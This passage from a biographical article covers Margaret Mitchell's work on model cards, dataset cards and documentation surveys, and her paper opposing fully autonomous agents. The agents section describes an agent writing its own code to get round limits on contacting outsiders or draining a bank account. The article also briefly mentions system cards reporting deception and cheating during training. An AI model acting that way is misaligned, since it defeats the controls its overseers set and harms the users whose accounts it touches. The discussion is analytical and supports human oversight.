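The organizers of the fairness conference that had accepted the Stochastic Parrots paper dropped Google as a sponsor. Simonite describes this as one consequence of Gebru's exit and does not link it specifically to Mitchell's dismissal.

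Simonite reports that Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario, who researches how AI affects society, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. He was protesting against the company's treatment of the Ethical AI team as a whole, so his protest covered both cases. When he applied in December 2020, he thought of the team as a "strong example" of what researchers inside a company could do.

Google replied that hundreds of its employees still worked on responsible AI and that it planned to hire more. It portrayed Mitchell and Gebru's group as a small part of that effort. Dean admitted in May 2021 that the company had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. At its developer conference that month, Google nevertheless announced that large language models, which Gebru and Mitchell had criticized, would play a bigger part in its search engine and voice assistant.

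## Work at Hugging Face on model cards and AI ethics

In August 2021, six months after Google dismissed her, Mitchell announced that she was joining Hugging Face, a start-up with an open library of language models. More than 5,000 organizations, including Google, used its platform. Silicon Republic reported that she would start in October and work on tools to keep bias out of the datasets used to train AI models.

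The company's site, the Hub, now hosts models of every kind. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) counted 2,942,466 public ones in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. Mitchell still works at Hugging Face as Chief Ethics Scientist, according to the biography published with *Curating Minds*, her keynote for the 2026 RecSys conference on recommender systems. Much of her work at the company has built on model cards, which she and her colleagues invented at Google.

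### What goes into a model card

In 2018 a developer who wanted to use somebody else's trained model usually had no way to find out which people it worked badly for. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, wrote that such errors came to light only after release, when the people they harmed complained. Gebru was one of the nine authors. They proposed that every released model come with a document of one or two pages, in nine parts:

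- model details, such as who built it, when, and under what license
- intended use, including uses it does not suit
- factors that could change the results, such as a person's age, the camera or the lighting
- metrics, meaning which errors the developers measured and why
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results for each group
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

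The quantitative analyses are central to the proposal. They use disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for each group and for combinations of groups. To explain why combinations matter, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" cites a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The women the company hired were white secretaries, and the Black people it hired were male factory workers. The judges reasoned that because the company hired many women and many Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women.

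Mitchell had a tactical reason for choosing a document. In her Senate testimony, she said she realized that responsible practices might do better at a company that rewarded launches if she "could turn those practices into launches". An engineer could publish a model card and get credit for it, unlike a warning given in a meeting.

### The smile detector

The paper's first worked example is a smile detector, the kind of system Mitchell had studied when she arrived at Google. The team tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs in which annotators had marked each face as male or female and as young or old. They calculated four error rates for each group, including these two:

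- False negative rate = smiling people the detector missed ÷ all smiling people
- False discovery rate = unsmiling people it labeled as smiling ÷ all people it labeled as smiling

The smile detector had a higher false negative rate for men than for women, meaning it missed men's smiles more often. Its false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, so its "smiling" labels were wrong most often on their photographs. Error rates ranged from about 4% to 14%, and a single overall score would have hidden both patterns. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector might suit an app that picks out fun moments from a photo album, and that further training on pictures of older men could help.

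Because CelebA had no labels for race or skin type, the team could not check for the failure that Gebru and Buolamwini had found in commercial face software, and said so in the card's caveats. Disaggregated evaluation needs test data with the right labels, and often nobody has collected such data.

The second example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a system that scores how toxic an online comment is. Its first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth version did much better. Users had noticed the problem before the card was written. The paper suggests that a card at the original launch might have revealed it earlier. It also acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, and recommends outside audits.

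### New templates, and cards for data

At Hugging Face, Mitchell revised the model card format with Ezi Ozoani and Marissa Gerchick. Their 2022 *Model Card Guidebook* introduced a new template and a tool for making cards without programming, and included a study of how people used them.

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* splits the writing among three roles, though one person may fill several. The developer covers training and test results. A "sociotechnic", who might be a lawyer or a sociologist, covers bias and risks, and a project organizer covers the model's uses and keeps the card up to date. A newer section covers whether the model is safe for children and whether anyone has tested it for making non-consensual intimate images.

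Both that section and the card itself are optional. Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, part of its course for developers, says that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". According to the annotated template, evaluation should ideally be disaggregated, but people mostly use the evaluation part of the card for overall scores.

The company applied the same idea to data with dataset cards, which describe what a dataset contains, how it was made and what biases it may have. Hugging Face's *Create a dataset card* credits Mitchell's model cards as the inspiration. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards and found that 84% of their section titles matched ones Hugging Face had suggested. People evidently follow a template's headings, but matching titles show little about what they wrote in each section.

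Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Data*, wanted numbers as well as descriptions. Developers routinely test models, they argued, but train them on datasets they know very little about. They defined a data measurement as a number that expresses how much of some property the data has, calculated from the data itself. They sorted existing methods into five kinds:

- distance, or how far apart two items or collections are
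- density, or how much information a given amount of data holds
- diversity, or how varied the items are
- tendency, or what is typical
- association, or what occurs together

One measure of association is pointwise mutual information, which for two words x and y is

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability of finding the words together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. The score is zero if the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they appear together more often. A high score for "engineer" and "he" would have alerted developers, before they trained a model, to the assumption that Mitchell's team found in Gmail's Smart Reply.

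Developers can also compare batches of data as they collect them and drop a poor source early. The paper warns that some measurements reflect the prejudices of the people who designed them, especially scores for "quality", which can exclude writing by marginalized groups. Nobody can yet reliably predict how a given property of the data will change a model's behavior. Mitchell told the Senate that this science was immature and asked for research grants to develop it.

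### How many models have cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) was the first large survey of model cards and used data from October 2022. Of 74,970 models on the Hub, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to find which sections people had filled in.

| Section | All cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
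|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model and left out where it might fail. Software had generated about 85% of the few environmental impact sections. Developers who reported test results tended to give them only for the test set as a whole, so even completed evaluation sections often lacked the breakdown by group that model cards were meant to provide.

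Cards have since become more common. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg found them on 67% of 1.86 million models. But people often publish modified versions of other people's models, and the cards for these versions are on average about half as long as the originals' cards. About 30% of modified models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

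Popular models are better documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75% of the models had some safety information. Much of that information consisted of general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no description of how anyone had tested for it. In a smaller check, *Learning From the Best* (2026) found material on intended use, limitations or risks in 12 of 18 popular cards.

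The gaps are wider outside that top group. Among 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, Erfan and colleagues found that 73% listed a license and only 39% listed a dataset. Their automated tool may miss details that developers wrote in ordinary prose, so the true figures could be somewhat higher.

Mitchell's format has therefore succeeded as a habit. Her main idea, test results broken down by group, has spread much less.

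### Laws and system cards

Few of these developers have a legal duty to write more. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both require companies to disclose safety risks, but Chae and colleagues point out that these duties apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations under the EU law and 10²⁶ under the California law. Only the largest models reach those thresholds, and most models on the Hub are far smaller.

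The companies that build the largest models publish their own, much longer documents, often called system cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared several with the 2018 proposal. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 covered biological risks, cybersecurity and deception, and included tests by outside organizations. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 covered the risks of agents and attempts to cheat during training. These documents cover dangerous abilities far more extensively than Mitchell's team asked for in 2018.

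They are uneven, however. The same researchers had language models score the public documentation of 50 models. Companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most others scored below 60%. The documentation lost the most points on deception, 148 out of 200 across all the models. Because the researchers chose the weights and AI did the scoring, the exact scores matter less than the size of the gap between companies.

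### Whether documentation changes what people build

A company can accurately describe a harmful system in a model card and still release it. Chae and colleagues similarly object that a card can inform people but cannot forbid a use or settle who is responsible for the damage. They want binding licenses and usage policies alongside it. Gebru herself sounded disappointed in an interview with Satyanarayana (*Timnit Gebru*, 2026), where she listed "appropriate documentation" among the basic practices that people in AI were not following.

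Mitchell answered this kind of objection in her testimony. She argued that developers who have to list the ways people will use a system must first think about them, and that those required to demonstrate fair results before release will keep working until they can. She suggested that lawmakers regulate what companies have to show, such as equal performance across protected groups, and let the companies work out how to achieve it.

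Mitchell's proposals would make documentation compulsory for large deployed systems, starting with an analysis of foreseeable harms before development begins. To guide that analysis, she drew up a chart with intended and unintended uses on one axis and the people who use a system and the people it affects on the other. Companies would also document their training data, but they could show private or commercially sensitive material to independent reviewers under a nondisclosure agreement, which addresses the common objection that transparency gives away trade secrets.

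The argument is plausible, but it assumes that developers have to publish results for each group. The Hub does not require this, and many people let software write the card. Liang and colleagues ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads rose moderately compared with similar models. This gives developers who want users some reason to write a card, but the experiment did not test whether writing one leads anyone to build a better model. A fair test of Mitchell's claim would compare developers' models before and after a rule required them to publish results for each group.

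### "General purpose" as a myth

The 2018 model card format relies on developers to say what a model is for, which is hard with a large language model because people use it for almost anything. In her testimony, Mitchell called "general purpose" a myth, or a way of not being clear. She wrote that developers train these systems on data that happens to contain many tasks, and that anyone who calls the result general is declining to name those tasks.

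Mitchell was especially doubtful of claims that models had developed abilities their training data could not explain. Google had said that its PaLM model could translate Bengali although it had never been trained on matching sentences in Bengali and English. Mitchell, who knew how loosely companies tracked their training data, did not believe it. Her rule of thumb was that a model can probably produce whatever is in its data, though she acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether it can produce more than that.

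Mitchell's point holds up better as advice about documentation than as a prediction of what models can do. No model works for everything, and "general" is a poor substitute for a list of tested uses. But by late 2026, general models were writing software and solving famous open problems in mathematics. Their training data surely included a lot of mathematics, but it could not have included proofs that nobody had found. A developer who looked only for tasks already in the data would have badly underestimated these systems.

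### The case against fully autonomous agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and takes actions, such as running code, with some independence. Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, all at Hugging Face, argued against building the most independent kind in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They complained that companies used "agent" for everything from a simple chatbot to a system that runs itself, and proposed a five-level scale of autonomy.

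| Level | What the model decides | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths to take | How each step works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

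They argue that risk grows as people hand over control. They reviewed research and product descriptions, picked out 14 values such as privacy and accuracy, and examined how increasing autonomy affected each. Some problems exist at every level of autonomy because language models make mistakes, but when an agent acts on its own, one mistake can lead to more, and an agent with access to a bank account can empty it.

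They draw their sharpest distinction on security. At the first four levels, developers choose what code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might find a way to do so that the developers never thought of.

Mitchell and colleagues concede that more autonomy can bring real benefits, since a capable agent could help a blind person navigate a busy staircase or save people hours of routine work. They also consider the view that fully autonomous systems could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change, but argue that people should keep some control over even the most capable AI. They recommend reliable ways to override agents and better ways to check that agents stay within their limits. As a warning, they cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North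 America, and people discovered the error by checking other systems.

The false alarm is a good argument for human checks, but it involved a faulty warning system rather than software that wrote its own code. The paper also relies mostly on reasoning about what could go wrong, and gives no count of how often agents at each level had caused harm.

A more serious problem is how the paper defines the top level of its scale. The scale puts any model that writes and runs new code there, while elsewhere the paper reserves "fully autonomous" for systems that do this "beyond predefined constraints". The difference hardly mattered in early 2025, but agents are now widely used, constantly write and run code, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. By the scale's definition, developers have already built what the paper opposed, and its statement that such agents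 have "no clear benefit" is out of date. By the narrower definition, an agent that works in a sealed-off computer and that a person can stop is still only partly autonomous, and the paper's advice amounts to keeping those limits in place. That advice is much easier to defend, because the usefulness of agents does not show that anyone can safely remove the limits.

Mitchell's 2026 keynote, *Curating Minds*, was about the recommender systems that choose what people see online. According to the abstract, personalization risks polarizing people, those with money get first access to users' attention, and generative AI makes matters worse by distorting people's sense of what is real. As with agents, she treats the design of these systems as a set of choices about values, and argues that different priorities could produce recommender systems that broaden what people know.
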